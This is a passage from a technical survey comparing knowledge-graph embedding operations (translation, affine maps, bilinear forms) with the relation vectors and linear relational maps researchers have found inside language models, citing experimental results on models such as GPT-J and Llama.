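sᵀMo = oᵀMᵀs

The transposed matrix Mᵀ gives (o, s) the same score that M gives (s, o), so it represents the inverse relation. If M = Mᵀ, both directions get the same score and the relation is symmetric.

A full matrix has n² entries for n coordinates, and *A Non-commutative Bilinear Model for Answering Path Queries in Knowledge Graphs* (2019) attributes RESCAL's overfitting to this number of entries. In *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases* (2014), Yang, Yih and colleagues proposed DistMult, which allows non-zero entries only on the diagonal and therefore treats every relation as symmetric. In their tests on FB15k, DistMult still ranked the correct entity in the top ten 57.7% of the time, compared with 51.9% for full matrices and 53.9% for TransE. On the 401 most frequent relations, it found 46.7%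 of the objects of one-to-many relations, compared with 17.4% for TransE.

DistMult does this well, even though it cannot tell a relation from its inverse, because the data make the resulting errors easy to rule out. Sun and colleagues explain that it gives (USA, nationality, Obama) the same score as (Obama, nationality, USA), but a country is never the subject of "nationality". Reversed triples are harder to rule out on WN18, where nearly every entity is a word, and there DistMult's average of 1/rank was 0.797, compared with 0.941 for ComplEx.

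ComplEx, which Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues introduced in *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction* (2016), restores direction at little cost. Its vectors are complex, and it reverses the sign of the object's imaginary part before multiplying. If a relation has the number p + iq at some coordinate, this amounts to a bilinear form on the real and imaginary parts with the 2 × 2 block

| | object, real part | object, imaginary part |
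|---|---|---|
| subject, real part | p | q |
| subject, imaginary part | −q | p |

Swapping subject and object leaves the p terms unchanged and reverses the sign of the q terms. A relation is therefore symmetric if every q is 0, and reversing the sign of every q gives its inverse. ComplEx can represent any knowledge graph exactly if it has enough coordinates, according to a result cited in *On Inductive Abilities of Latent Factor Models for Relational Learning*.

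### Multiplying two relation matrices

A two-step relation such as "mother's husband" passes through an intermediate entity m. To score it with bilinear forms, one can multiply the scores of the two steps and sum over all entities:

Σₘ (sᵀM₁m)(mᵀM₂o) = sᵀM₁(Σₘ mmᵀ)M₂o

The outer product mmᵀ is the matrix with mᵢmⱼ in row i and column j. If the outer products of all entity vectors sum to the identity, the middle term drops out and M₁M₂ is the matrix of the two-step relation. A multiple of the identity also works, because it only rescales the scores. With the score sᵀMo, the first step is on the left, so "father" is M(mother) times M(husband). Affine maps compose in the opposite order, W₂W₁.

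The condition holds exactly if each entity has a coordinate of its own, as the three siblings did. Guu, Miller and Liang (2015) point out in *Traversing Knowledge Graphs in Vector Space* that the product then counts the paths from s to o. With fewer coordinates, the vectors must be spread evenly over all directions, and the condition fails if they have a large component in common. The scores of single steps must also be close to 0 or 1, since small errors add up over thousands of possible intermediate entities.

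Ordinary training doesn't ensure any of this. Guu and colleagues measured the share of wrong candidates that ranked below a correct answer, a measure on which guessing scores 50%. On multi-step questions from Freebase, full matrices trained only on single facts scored 58.0%, and training on paths raised this to 83.5%. Even when the training data contained every step of the path, the matrices trained on single facts scored only 49.3%. Also without path training, full matrices scored 84.7% on WordNet and TransE scored 86.2% on Freebase.

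The table summarizes the operations. For the first four, it assumes that a triple counts as true if its error is at most ε.

| Operation | Several objects per subject | Several subjects per object | Symmetric relation | Inverse | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (TransE) | objects within 2ε | subjects within 2ε | only if it links everyone to themselves | −r | add the vectors; order has no effect |
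| Projection and translation (TransH) | objects free along w only | subjects free along w only | only if it links everyone to themselves | same w, −d | not in general |
| Rotation (RotatE) | objects within 2ε | subjects within 2ε | every angle 0 or π | reverse the angles | add the angles; order has no effect |
| Affine map | objects within 2ε | yes, if W removes their differences | W² = I and Wb = −b | only if W has an inverse | W₂W₁ and W₂b₁ + b₂ |
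| Bilinear, full matrix (RESCAL) | yes | yes | M = Mᵀ | Mᵀ | M₁M₂, if outer products sum to roughly the identity |
| Bilinear, diagonal (DistMult) | yes | yes | always | same as the relation itself | as RESCAL, but order has no effect |
| Bilinear, complex (ComplEx) | yes | yes | q = 0 throughout | reverse the sign of q | as RESCAL, but order has no effect |

### Which premises hold in a language model

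The results above assume that every entity has one vector, that subjects and objects share a space, and that a fixed score determines which triples are true.

A language model computes a new vector for an entity in every context and at every layer, so the assumption that each entity has one vector generally fails. But it holds exactly at each layer when the subject comes first, as in "Poland's capital is" and "Poland's currency is", because later words cannot affect the vector at "Poland". The same vector must then serve every relation.

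Whether a method assumes that subject and object vectors share a space depends on where it takes the object's vector from. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) took it from two places in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, using small language models trained from scratch on facts about 1,000 artificial families. Their affine maps led from the subject's vector at some layer to the last-layer vector from which the model predicts the object. Their translations and bilinear forms instead linked the vectors of two names at the same layer.

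The conditions for symmetric relations apply only to the same-layer case. A map from a middle layer to the output cannot take its own result as input, so W² = I has no meaning for it. (Some knowledge graph methods separate the two roles as well. *Representation Learning for Words and Entities* (2019) recommends two vectors per entity, one for each role, to help RESCAL with relations that are transitive but not symmetric.)

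The bilinear algebra can hold within one layer. In a model that had learned to infer facts missing from its training data, bilinear forms picked the right relative in unseen families more than 95% of the time in layers 6 to 9 of 12, compared with a third for guessing within the family. Transposed matrices worked for inverse relations and products for two-step ones, although Kim and colleagues print the products in the reverse of the order their score requires. A second model trained on the same facts had none of this structure. No one in these families has two sons or two brothers, so the experiment doesn't cover one-to-many relations. Kim and colleagues also leave open whether large pretrained models have such structure.

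Language models use softmax to turn token scores into probabilities. That alone doesn't set them apart, since Kadlec, Bajgar and Kleindienst note in *Knowledge Base Completion* (2017) that earlier researchers had already trained DistMult with softmax. The more important difference from TransE is that the output layer uses dot products instead of distances. If x is the final vector and u(o) is the stored output vector for token o, the token's score is u(o)·x. A single x can therefore give several correct objects high scores without their output vectors being close together. For example, when x = (5, 5), tokens with output vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both score 5, although x is close to neither.

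This also changes what separates affine maps from bilinear forms. Reading out Ws + b with dot products gives the score

u(o)·(Ws + b) = sᵀWᵀu(o) + b·u(o)

which is a bilinear form with M = Wᵀ, plus a fixed bonus for each object. *Analogical Inference for Multi-Relational Embeddings* (2017) makes the same connection for knowledge graphs, where it starts from a linear map and scores triples with a bilinear form.

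For translation, a new limit replaces the old ones. If the model adds r to s just before the output layer, token o scores u(o)·s + u(o)·r. The first term doesn't depend on the relation, and the second doesn't depend on the subject. Suppose that Ann was born in Paris and died in Rome, while Bea was born in Rome and died in Paris. Switching from "born in" to "died in" changes the lead of Paris over Rome by

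(u(Paris) − u(Rome)) · (r(died) − r(born))

which is the same for both women. The lead has to become negative for Ann and positive for Bea, so no choice of vectors gets all four facts right. Rescaling the final vector doesn't help, because it cannot change which city is ahead.

Siblings are a similar case. If Ann's vector favours the token "Ann" over "Ben" and Ben's favours "Ben" over "Ann", no single added vector can reverse both preferences. This argument doesn't require a shared space or a tolerance, but the addition must be the last step, because later layers can process the same added vector differently for different subjects.

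### Predictions for language models

These arguments lead to seven predictions that experiments on language models can test.

1. A relation vector added just before the output should work where the relation mainly selects a type of answer, as with capitals. It should fail on swapped pairs, such as places of birth and death, unless further layers process the sum.
2. Affine maps should outperform translations most where very different subjects share an object, because the matrix can remove the differences between the subjects.
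3. An operation that yields one vector per subject can rank several correct objects above all the wrong ones, but their probabilities sum to at most 1. Agreement on the top token should therefore be lower for one-to-many relations, even where the ranking is good.
4. For a symmetric relation, a fixed vector should often return the subject itself, or work in only one direction.
5. A map from a middle layer to the output should not answer the reverse question. The transpose of a bilinear form, or the inverse of an affine map, should do so only if both entities' vectors come from the same space.
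6. Moving a subject's vector by δ to change one fact shifts the result of any other relation by W′δ, where W′ is that relation's matrix, or by all of δ if the relation is a translation. Such an edit should therefore affect other facts about the same subject. It should not change the reverse fact, which the model recalls from a different vector.
7. If unlearning suppresses an answer but leaves the subject's vector intact, an affine map fitted on other subjects should still recover the object.

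## Offset vectors found inside language models

Word embeddings, which assign each word a single vector whatever its context, gave early evidence that training on plain text can produce relations that act as vector translations. The offset from "man" to "king" (the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man") is roughly the same as the offset from "woman" to "queen", so adding it to "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Language models don't represent each word with one fixed vector, but researchers have still found relation vectors in them. Adding some of these vectors produces the answer directly, as in TransE. Adding others only triggers a computation in later layers, and the geometric limits of translation don't apply to them.

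### Why word co-occurrence produces offsets

Allen, Balažević and Hospedales (2019), in *Interpreting Knowledge Graph Relation Representation from Word Embeddings*, explain offsets by the words that tend to occur near a given word. They build on earlier work showing that common embedding methods approximately compress a large table, with a row for each word w and a column for each nearby word c. Each entry is

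PMI(w, c) = log [P(w, c) / (P(w)P(c))] = log P(c | w) − log P(c)

where P(c | w) is the probability of finding c near w. Suppose that "throne" is fifty times as likely near "king" as near "man", and also fifty times as likely near "queen" as near "woman", and that the two ratios agree for every other nearby word too. Logarithms turn equal ratios into equal differences, and log P(c) cancels, so for every c

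PMI(king, c) − PMI(man, c) ≈ PMI(queen, c) − PMI(woman, c)

If the compression is close to linear, the embeddings also share an offset. Allen and colleagues call such a shared change in neighbouring words a context shift.

A relation should therefore appear as a fixed offset when all its pairs have the same context shift, which makes it one-to-one apart from synonyms. Other relations need more than addition. "Milk" and "cheese" are related because both occur near words like "dairy" and "breakfast", so their vectors agree in some directions and differ in others, and only a projection can pick out the directions in which they agree. In a one-to-many relation such as "has city", the added context differs from one city to the next, and so does the offset. For the general case, Allen and colleagues derive the condition

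Ps + r ≈ Po

where the matrix P keeps only the directions that matter to the relation. Some analogies that look reasonable have no fixed offset at all. A car has an engine and a bus has seats, but there is no reason to expect the same change in neighbouring words from "car" to "engine" as from "bus" to "seats".

Their results for WN18RR, the set of dictionary relations, partly support this account. TransE put the right entity in the top ten for 93% of test questions about "derivationally related form", but for only 4% about "has part" and 2% about "hypernym". The theory can explain the high score, because closely related words have similar vectors and need almost no offset. In a variant of TransE with an extra bias for each entity, the vectors for the three relations between closely related words were 0.45 to 0.97 long, compared with 1.53 to 3.18 for the others. But these three relations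 are also largely symmetric, so a translation would need short vectors for them anyway. The low scores are weaker evidence about translation, since even the best method, which used both a matrix and an added vector, reached only 28% for "hypernym".

The two words of a pair don't need to occur together for an offset to form. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) notes that an analogy survives even when all the word pairs involved in it are removed from the training text. It explains this with a model in which each word has yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, that determine which other words it tends to occur with.

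### An added vector that turns countries into capitals

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for offsets at the last token of a prompt. They gave GPT-2 Medium one worked example, the capital of Somalia, and then asked for the capital of Poland. After each layer they applied the output layer to see which token scored highest. The model has 24 layers, numbered from 0, and the early ones gave nonsense. Three stages followed:

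1. The subject surfaces. In layers 15 to 18, the top token is "Poland".
2. The feed-forward part of layer 19 adds a vector, and the top token becomes "Warsaw".
3. "Warsaw" stays on top through the last layer.

On average, the same stages appeared in other models, up to the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, on questions the models answered correctly. When the prompt already contained the answer, the stages disappeared and the feed-forward parts mattered much less. When Merullo and colleagues removed 24 of these parts from BLOOM, its accuracy at capitalizing colour words fell by 73 percentage points, to 1%, but by only 17 points when the model could copy the answer from the prompt.

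To test whether the added vector carries the relation, the researchers took it from the Poland prompt and substituted it for the feed-forward outputs of layers 18 to 23 on new prompts. These repeated three random words and a country, as in "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The model would normally predict "China" next, and nothing in the prompt refers to capitals. The researchers ran the same test for uppercasing and past tenses. The right answer became the top token in 21.3% of cases for capitals, 53.5% for uppercasing and 7.8% for past tenses.

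The rankings improved more consistently than these percentages suggest. Based on the average of 1/rank, the vector raised the correct capital from about tenth place to third. For US states, a different kind of subject, it raised the correct capital from about 17th to fourth. The vector came from a single prompt in each case, so it generalizes to other subjects. But it had no real effect for about 37% of countries, usually leaving the country's own name as the top prediction, and it sometimes produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia.

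This experiment comes close to testing a true translation. Replacing the feed-forward outputs with a constant vector removes most of the processing that could treat the sum differently for each subject. Later attention still runs, but the prompt contains no capital for it to copy. The result fits the prediction that a vector added near the output should work when the relation mainly selects a type of answer. Beijing already ranks fairly high for the "China" vector, so adding a vector that favours cities can be enough. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025) analyses an idealized version of this situation, in which an answer's vector is the sum of a part common to the whole task and a part specific to the item.

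However, replacing the output of any one late layer moved the right answer up the model's ranking but not to the top, which suggests that the model normally makes several similar additions in a row. In another model, GPT-J, uppercasing again worked well, but the effect was weaker for past tenses and only slightly positive for capital cities. Merullo and colleagues suggest that GPT-J may solve these tasks in a less general way, or that they chose the wrong layers for it.

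They also report that subtracting the uppercasing vector lowercases a word, as expected of a translation, but their figures are less conclusive. Subtraction reduced accuracy to zero when the answer needed a capital letter, but it also lowered accuracy when the answer was in lower case, so some of the effect may be general disruption.

### Does this require a one-to-one relation?

Merullo and colleagues conclude that the model uses this mechanism only for one-to-one relations. They base this on six further tasks, where they checked whether the subject surfaced before the answer at the last token.

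| Task | Example | Type | Accuracy of GPT-2 Medium | Subject surfaces first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal to category | anaconda, snake | many-to-many | 30.4% | no |
| Name to nationality | Balzac, French | many-to-one | 73.2% | no |
| Country to official language | Argentina, Spanish | many-to-many | 71.2% | no |
| Adjective to "un-" form | able, unable | one-to-one | 12.0% | yes |
| Verb to third person | become, becomes | one-to-one | 22.4% | yes |
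| Noun to plural | album, albums | one-to-one | 51.6% | only sometimes |

The most informative comparison is between capitals and official languages. "Poland" surfaces when the question is about a capital, but on average countries don't surface when it is about a language, although the model answers 71.2% of the language questions correctly. Both tasks start from countries, so differences between the subjects cannot explain this. The other results are less clear. The model could hardly do the "un-" task, and plurals mostly failed to show the pattern, even though the relation is one-to-one and the model was much more accurate on it. Merullo and colleagues count plurals as a success in one place and call the results mostly negative in another.

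These six tasks also provide weaker evidence than the original three because they involved no transplants. Even if the subject doesn't surface, the last token's vector may contain it in a form the output layer doesn't reveal, and a stored vector might still work.

The tasks also do not isolate one-to-many relations. In all three failures, several subjects share an object. For example, many people are French, and many countries have Spanish as an official language. Separating the two possibilities would require a one-to-many relation such as "developed".

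An offset vector could also work when subjects share an object, because the output layer uses dot products. If the vector for "Argentina" already favours "Spanish" over other languages, adding a vector that favours languages in general would produce the right answer. The model may use another route for these relations, such as the attention heads that Geva and colleagues found extracting attributes from the subject. Merullo and colleagues say it is unclear when each mechanism operates. They speculate that a model copies the plain subject to the last token and transforms it there when earlier layers could not add the relevant information to the subject's own vector.

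### Vectors that trigger a computation

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) built a different kind of vector using the outputs of attention heads. They gave a model ten example pairs, such as words and their opposites, followed by a new word, and recorded each head's average output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the relation, inserted the recorded output of one head at a time, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. To get a relation's function vector, they summed the average outputs for that relation from the heads that helped most across many tasks, using ten heads in GPT-J.

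When GPT-J was given no examples, adding this vector at layer 9 of its 28 layers raised its accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. The same procedure raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions the model could answer when given ten examples. With the vector added, GPT-J was most accurate on capitals, at 83.2%, and least accurate on past tenses, at 19.7%.

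Todd and colleagues give three reasons why this cannot be a simple offset. One is that it works for antonyms, which are symmetric. An exact offset for them would have to be zero, yet the antonym vector reached 48.2% accuracy in GPT-J. That figure alone doesn't rule out an offset, because one that worked in only one direction could still answer half of the questions if the test contained every pair in both orders. The same vector reached 67.7% when they added it to sentences such as "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", but this average doesn't separate the two directions either. Other experiments have tested two-way mappings directly.

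The effect of layer depth is stronger evidence that adding a function vector does not itself produce the answer. If it did, it should still work just before the output, but function vectors work best in early and middle layers and have almost no effect in late ones. The capital vector that Merullo and colleagues found, by contrast, has its strongest effects in late layers.

Passing the capital vector through the output layer gives "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", so the vector favours a type of answer. To test whether this fully explains how such vectors work, Todd and colleagues constructed vectors that favour the same 100 words to the same degree as the originals. These reached only 4.8% on antonyms but 58.1% on capitals, although the result for capitals varied a lot between runs. Much of the effect on capitals may therefore come from favouring city names, but antonyms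 clearly require more than favouring certain words.

Function vectors can also be added and subtracted, but the arithmetic combines tasks rather than entities. For example, adding the vectors for "repeat the last item" and "capital of the first item", then subtracting the one for "repeat the first item", should make the model give the capital of the last country in a list. GPT-J did so 60% of the time with the combined vector, compared with 32% when it saw ten examples of the combined task. The same method was only 7% accurate for the antonym of the last word and 6% for its French translation.

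### Relation representations from the middle layers

Function vectors come from examples, but an ordinary question also produces a representation of its relation. In *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024) looked for this representation at the last token of prompts like "Given banana, the color of this fruit is". They added noise to either the subject or the relation words, then restored the model's internal vectors one at a time. In Mistral 7B, restoring the last token's vector in layers 4 to 15 helped recover the answer when the noise affected the relation, but not when it affected the subject. From layer 16 on, it helped in both cases.

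They then copied the last token's vectors, from the first layer up to a chosen layer, from one prompt into a second with a different subject and relation. As in Agarwal's swaps, if the model answers about the second prompt's subject, only the relation was transferred, and if it gives the first prompt's answer, the first subject was transferred too.

| Relation | New subject's answer, copying up to layers 9–17 | Old answer, copying up to layers 9–17 | New subject's answer, copying up to layers 18–32 | Old answer, copying up to layers 18–32 |
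|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 88.3% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 94.1% |
| Country to language | 85.5% | 4.1% | 2.6% | 97.5% |
| Athlete to sport | 82.3% | 2.9% | 5.3% | 88.3% |
| Person to religion | 88.3% | 5.1% | 3.5% | 87.3% |

Copying the vectors works about as well for languages, sports and religions as for capitals, although many subjects share each answer. A model can therefore have a reusable representation of a many-to-one relation, despite whatever kept countries from surfacing in the language task of Merullo and colleagues. This doesn't make the relation a translation, because the copied vectors replace the last token's state instead of adding to it. Later attention must then bring in the subject, and later layers must find the answer.

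The extracted representation also works in a dialogue. When a user asks for Germany's currency but Wang and colleagues insert the representation for "capital", the model answers "Berlin". Across subjects, this succeeded 86.5% of the time for capitals and at least 71.5% for each of the other ten relations they tried.

The relation and the subject are not always cleanly separated. For grammatical tasks such as forming the past tense, information about the subject affects the last token from the first layer onwards, so no layer contains the relation alone. The gap between relation and subject also narrows when the relation comes before the subject in the prompt.

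The vectors described so far differ as follows.

| | Offset from a feed-forward part | Function vector | Extracted relation representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | one late feed-forward output | average outputs of selected attention heads | last token's vectors up to a middle layer |
| Use | replaces several late feed-forward outputs | added about a third of the way through | replaces the last token's vectors |
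| Effect in late layers | strongest | almost none | brings the old subject with it |
| What produces the answer | mainly the addition | later layers | later layers |

### Tests on newer models

Experiments in Nadaf's *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) support the view that most relation vectors are triggers, but also show that they contain more than the relation. Nadaf computed vectors for 12 tasks in six models based on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Each vector is the last token's average state in prompts with examples minus its average state in prompts without them. In Llama's base model, adding the capital vector at layer 4 of 32 gave 88.0% accuracy. Without the vector, the right capital was among the ten highest-scoring tokens for at most 5.6% of prompts at any layer.

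Nadaf concludes that the vectors carry instructions for later layers, not answers. That fits the finding that they work best at early layers, but two features of the experiment weaken the conclusion. A capital counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in five generated tokens, whereas the decoding test checked only the next token. The two measures could therefore differ even if the model handled the relation in the same way. The prompts also already named the relation, as in "The opposite of x is", so the vector may have caused the model to give a short answer instead of specifying which relation to apply.

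In these tests, success depended on the model as well as the relation type. For "hypernym", in which many words share one answer, accuracy was 8.5% in Llama's base model and 90.2% in Gemma's. The models also differed in where the answer could be decoded after the addition. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, the share of object colours that Nadaf could decode from intermediate layers rose from 1.2% to 91.8%, whereas in Llama and Gemma the share of decodable answers hardly changed for the tasks that had been hard to decode.

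Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested whether a relation gives the same function vector in different kinds of prompt. They used seven relations in two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, with open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, the vectors from open questions were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice questions.

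In Llama 3.1 70B, the effect of an antonym vector depended on the prompts it came from. Given "salty" in a prompt that mixed two tasks, the model tended to translate it into French. The antonym vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts favoured the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and the one from multiple-choice prompts mainly favoured an opening bracket.

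Opiełka and colleagues then chose heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation across formats. The resulting vectors raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points with all three formats. Few of these heads also make up function vectors. In each of the four models, the top 20 heads of each kind had between zero and four in common. However, the more consistent vectors generally had smaller effects and did little in prompts without examples. A vector that makes a model apply a relation is therefore not necessarily the model's most general representation of that relation.

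### Offsets in selected subspaces

A language model's vector for a word also contains much that has nothing to do with a given relation, such as spelling, which can hide a regular offset. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tried to remove this interference in Llama 2 7B. They used two groups of attention heads that copy earlier text: concept heads, which copy a word's meaning, and token heads, which copy its exact form. Summing the fixed matrices of 80 heads from one group gives a matrix L. The test for capitals is then whether

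L·Athens − L·Greece + L·China

is closer to L·Beijing than to the transformed vector of any other word in the task.

This succeeded 80% of the time with the concept heads, about as often as the model itself answered correctly after five examples, and 47% of the time with the untransformed vectors. The token heads helped more for word forms, such as going from "code" to "coding". Feucht and colleagues report accuracies of around 80% with them and around 30% without. Most of the 4,096 dimensions were unnecessary, since reducing L to rank 256 did not hurt performance.

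If r = L·Athens − L·Greece, the test becomes L·China + r ≈ L·Beijing. This is the condition Ps + r ≈ Po that Allen and colleagues derived from word co-occurrence, except that the same matrix is used for many relations. The limits of translation still apply within the matrix's subspace. Feucht and colleagues did not expect opposites to work, for the same reason that Todd and colleagues gave for antonyms, and they suggest that some many-to-one tasks fail because they don't form parallelograms. When the method failed on tasks such as present participles, the nearest word was often one of the three words in the sum, so the offset hadn't moved the result far enough from its starting point.

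The experiment compares stored vectors and never changes what the model does, so it is evidence only about decoding. Feucht and colleagues speculate that late feed-forward components work in the same subspace and that the capital vector of Merullo and colleagues may be the offset they measured, but no one has yet shown a common origin. Affine maps are a better simple description of recall than such offsets, since they outperform a translation baseline.

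Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems*, found subspaces without selecting heads. They took the 30 directions in which a model's internal vectors vary most and tested, for each direction, whether the answer's coordinate a is a weighted sum of the coordinates of the question word, q, and the separator before the answer, s:

a = αq + βs + γ

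In the three best directions, this fit accounted for 65% to 99% of the variation, depending on the task and the model. The six models included Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B. With shuffled answers, it accounted for at most 2%. But a good fit doesn't necessarily mean that the model computes the answer by addition. The model predicts the answer at the separator, so the separator's vector should already contain information about the answer by the late layers, where the fit was indeed best.

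Lee and Vijayan also altered the last token's vector along these directions in five middle layers. Across four models and three tasks, this changed the answer in 70% to 100% of trials, except for Gemma on products and companies, where it changed 9%. Equally large changes along the three worst directions altered at most 25% of answers. The best directions therefore affect the answer, but this does not show that the model uses vector addition there, because disrupting any important part of its state could have the same effect.

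## Affine relation maps inside language models

Hernandez and colleagues showed how to derive an affine relation map, o ≈ Ws + b, from a language model without any further training. Later researchers have mostly either refined this method or questioned what the maps represent.

### Estimating the map from derivatives

Let s be the subject representation at some layer, and let F(s) be the last-layer vector from which the model predicts the object, while the rest of the prompt stays fixed. F runs through many non-linear layers. Close to any one subject s₀, however, a smooth function is nearly affine:

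F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀) = Js + (F(s₀) − Js₀)

J is the Jacobian, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output coordinate i changes with coordinate j of the subject's vector. If F were exactly affine, J would be the same for every subject. Hernandez and colleagues took the average over eight subjects:

W = mean of Jᵢ  and  b = mean of (F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ)

For each of the eight, the prompt first lists the other seven with their answers, which shows the model what kind of answer to give.

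This W turns out to be too weak. Hernandez and colleagues followed the true output along the path from one subject to another and found that, for four relations, it changed 2.5 to 4.3 times as much as W predicted. They attribute this to the rescaling steps inside a transformer, which keep a change in the size of a vector from passing through. Their remedy is to multiply W by a constant:

o ≈ βWs + b

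Using β = 2.25 for all relations in GPT-J raised average faithfulness to 59%, from 43% with β = 1. With β = 0, the map ignores the subject and always gives the same output, which still matched the model's in 17% of cases. The need for β shows that F is not affine, since the slope of an affine function would need no correction. A faithful map can match the model's top token without describing its computation exactly.

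To measure faithfulness, they compared the top tokens that the output layer gives for F(s) and for the map's output. The causal test runs the map backwards. For the edit that gives Miles Davis a guitar, they took the output vector o′ of a real guitarist, Cat Stevens, and computed the change in the subject's vector as

Δs = W†(o′ − o)

W† is a low-rank inverse of W. If W shrinks a direction to a thousandth of its length, an exact inverse magnifies any noise in that direction a thousandfold. Hernandez and colleagues therefore inverted W only along the directions it stretches most. The best number of directions was between 17 and 243 out of 4,096, depending on the relation. Using more directions made the edits less successful but did not reduce faithfulness.

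### Results for 47 relations

Hernandez and colleagues tested 26 factual relations, 8 commonsense relations, 6 linguistic relations and 7 biases, such as the gender people associate with an occupation. They report robust maps for 48% of the relations, which matches the share with faithfulness above 60%. About two thirds exceed 50%. Faithfulness was 98% for adjectives and their comparatives, 88% for capitals and 76% for sports. It was only 6% for company CEOs, and no other method they tried did better, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies.

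Edits succeeded 81% of the time on average. For the relations that the researchers examined layer by layer, edits succeeded about as often as replacing the subject's whole vector with that of a subject that really had the new object. Edits also tended to succeed more often for relations with more faithful maps, with a correlation of 0.84.

Translation, which adds the average difference between output and subject vectors, was less faithful in all four categories, as was a regression fitted to the same eight examples. Translation is at a further disadvantage because it only works if the middle layer and the last layer use similar coordinates. Merullo and colleagues' capital offset acted within the late layers, where similar coordinates are more plausible. W may therefore both convert between the layers' coordinates and pick out the attribute, and the comparison can't separate these effects.

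The wording of the prompt made little difference, with faithfulness between 84% and 87% across four ways of asking for a capital. The layer mattered more. For sports, the map worked from layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J's 28 and then failed abruptly. When the prompts consisted only of names and sports, as in "LeBron James basketball", faithfulness kept improving in the later layers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that late layers replace information about the current word with information needed to predict the next one, which in these prompts is the sport.

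### Low rank and the number of objects

Unlike a translation, W can remove the differences between subjects that share an object, and it needs only a low rank if there are few distinct objects. Suppose a relation has m distinct objects and the map sends every subject exactly to its object's vector. These m vectors differ along at most m − 1 directions, so a W of rank m − 1 is enough and can send all other differences between subjects to zero. If there are two objects, rank 1 is enough. Translation works best for one-to-one relations, where every subject needs a different result.

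A relation with many distinct objects is harder for a low-rank W to represent. Even two dimensions can separate any number of objects, because when vectors are placed on a circle, each has the highest dot product with its own direction. But the margins shrink as the objects get closer together, so a small error in W can change the top token.

The scores for GPT-J partly support this. The table groups 46 of the relations by their number of distinct objects and averages the scores within each group. The last column gives the average number of directions used in the best edits.

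| Distinct objects | Relations | Faithfulness | Directions in W† |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | 14 | 76% | 92 |
| 11–50 | 19 | 55% | 111 |
| More than 50: word forms and antonyms | 4 | 89% | 172 |
| More than 50: all others | 9 | 28% | 167 |

Faithfulness falls as the number of objects grows, except for word forms and antonyms. Relations with fewer objects need fewer directions, but still far more than m − 1. The best edits used 131 directions for a person's occupation, which has 31 objects, and 198 for the instrument a person plays, which has six.

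Part of the trend comes from guessing, which is easier with fewer options, but guessing doesn't account for most of the agreement. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted affine maps by regression in four newer models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Averaged over 28 relations, the maps matched the model's answers for 53–56% of new subjects, compared with 20% for always giving the model's most common answer.

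Having many subjects per object does not make a relation easy, either. The dataset has 947 landmarks on five continents, and the map for them reached only 56%, well below the map for countries and capitals, which is a one-to-one relation. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, tested this directly on 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B. They found a weak rank correlation of 0.36 between subjects per object and faithfulness, just short of statistical significance. A low-rank matrix can represent many-to-one relations, but whether a good map exists depends largely on something else.

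### How prominent the answer already is

Rohweder and colleagues propose that the deciding factor is how strongly the subject's vector favours the answer before the prompt specifies a relation. They averaged Jacobians as Hernandez and colleagues did, but used the neutral prompt "x is known for" and averaged separately for each type of subject, such as people or countries. They then applied the resulting map to a subject's vector and measured how highly it ranked the answer the model gives when asked about a specific relation. Although the procedure uses neither the relation's prompt nor its objects, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness across the 28 relations. Controlling for the number of subjects per object raised the correlation to 0.76, and they found a correlation in all seven models they tested.

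This explains why some easily stated facts have no good map. In OLMo, as in GPT-J, the map for a person's father agreed with the model only about 7% of the time. When the model wrote freely about a subject, it named the father for 11% of people and the country for 96% of cities. An answer that is only weakly represented in the subject's vector may need processing that a single matrix can't approximate. Hernandez and colleagues similarly suggest that the model can't encode companies' CEOs linearly at one layer because there are too many names of people and companies.

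Maps for the gender of a name and the continent of a landmark did better than expected from the prominence of the answer, because there are so few possible answers. Maps for fathers, mothers and CEOs, which have many possible answers, did worse. Universities also did better than expected, but for a trivial reason. The model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map that always gives this token will often agree with the model. Rohweder and colleagues chose the best layer and β for each relation on the same subjects that they scored, so their faithfulness figures are probably somewhat too high.

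Prominence may in turn depend on the training text. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that relations have better linear maps when their subjects and objects occur together more often in that text, and that this holds throughout training. This is a correlation, so it does not show that adding text where they occur together would improve the map.

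### Word forms

Word forms are the clearest exception to the pattern in the table, since nearly every word has its own plural or past tense. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, split the affine map into its parts to see which are responsible for its predictions. They tested GPT-J, using only the word analogies it answered correctly from a set with 50 pairs per relation.

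| Operation | 14 word-form relations | Other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix and offset, βWs + b | 95% | 61% |
| Matrix alone, Ws | 90% | 40% |

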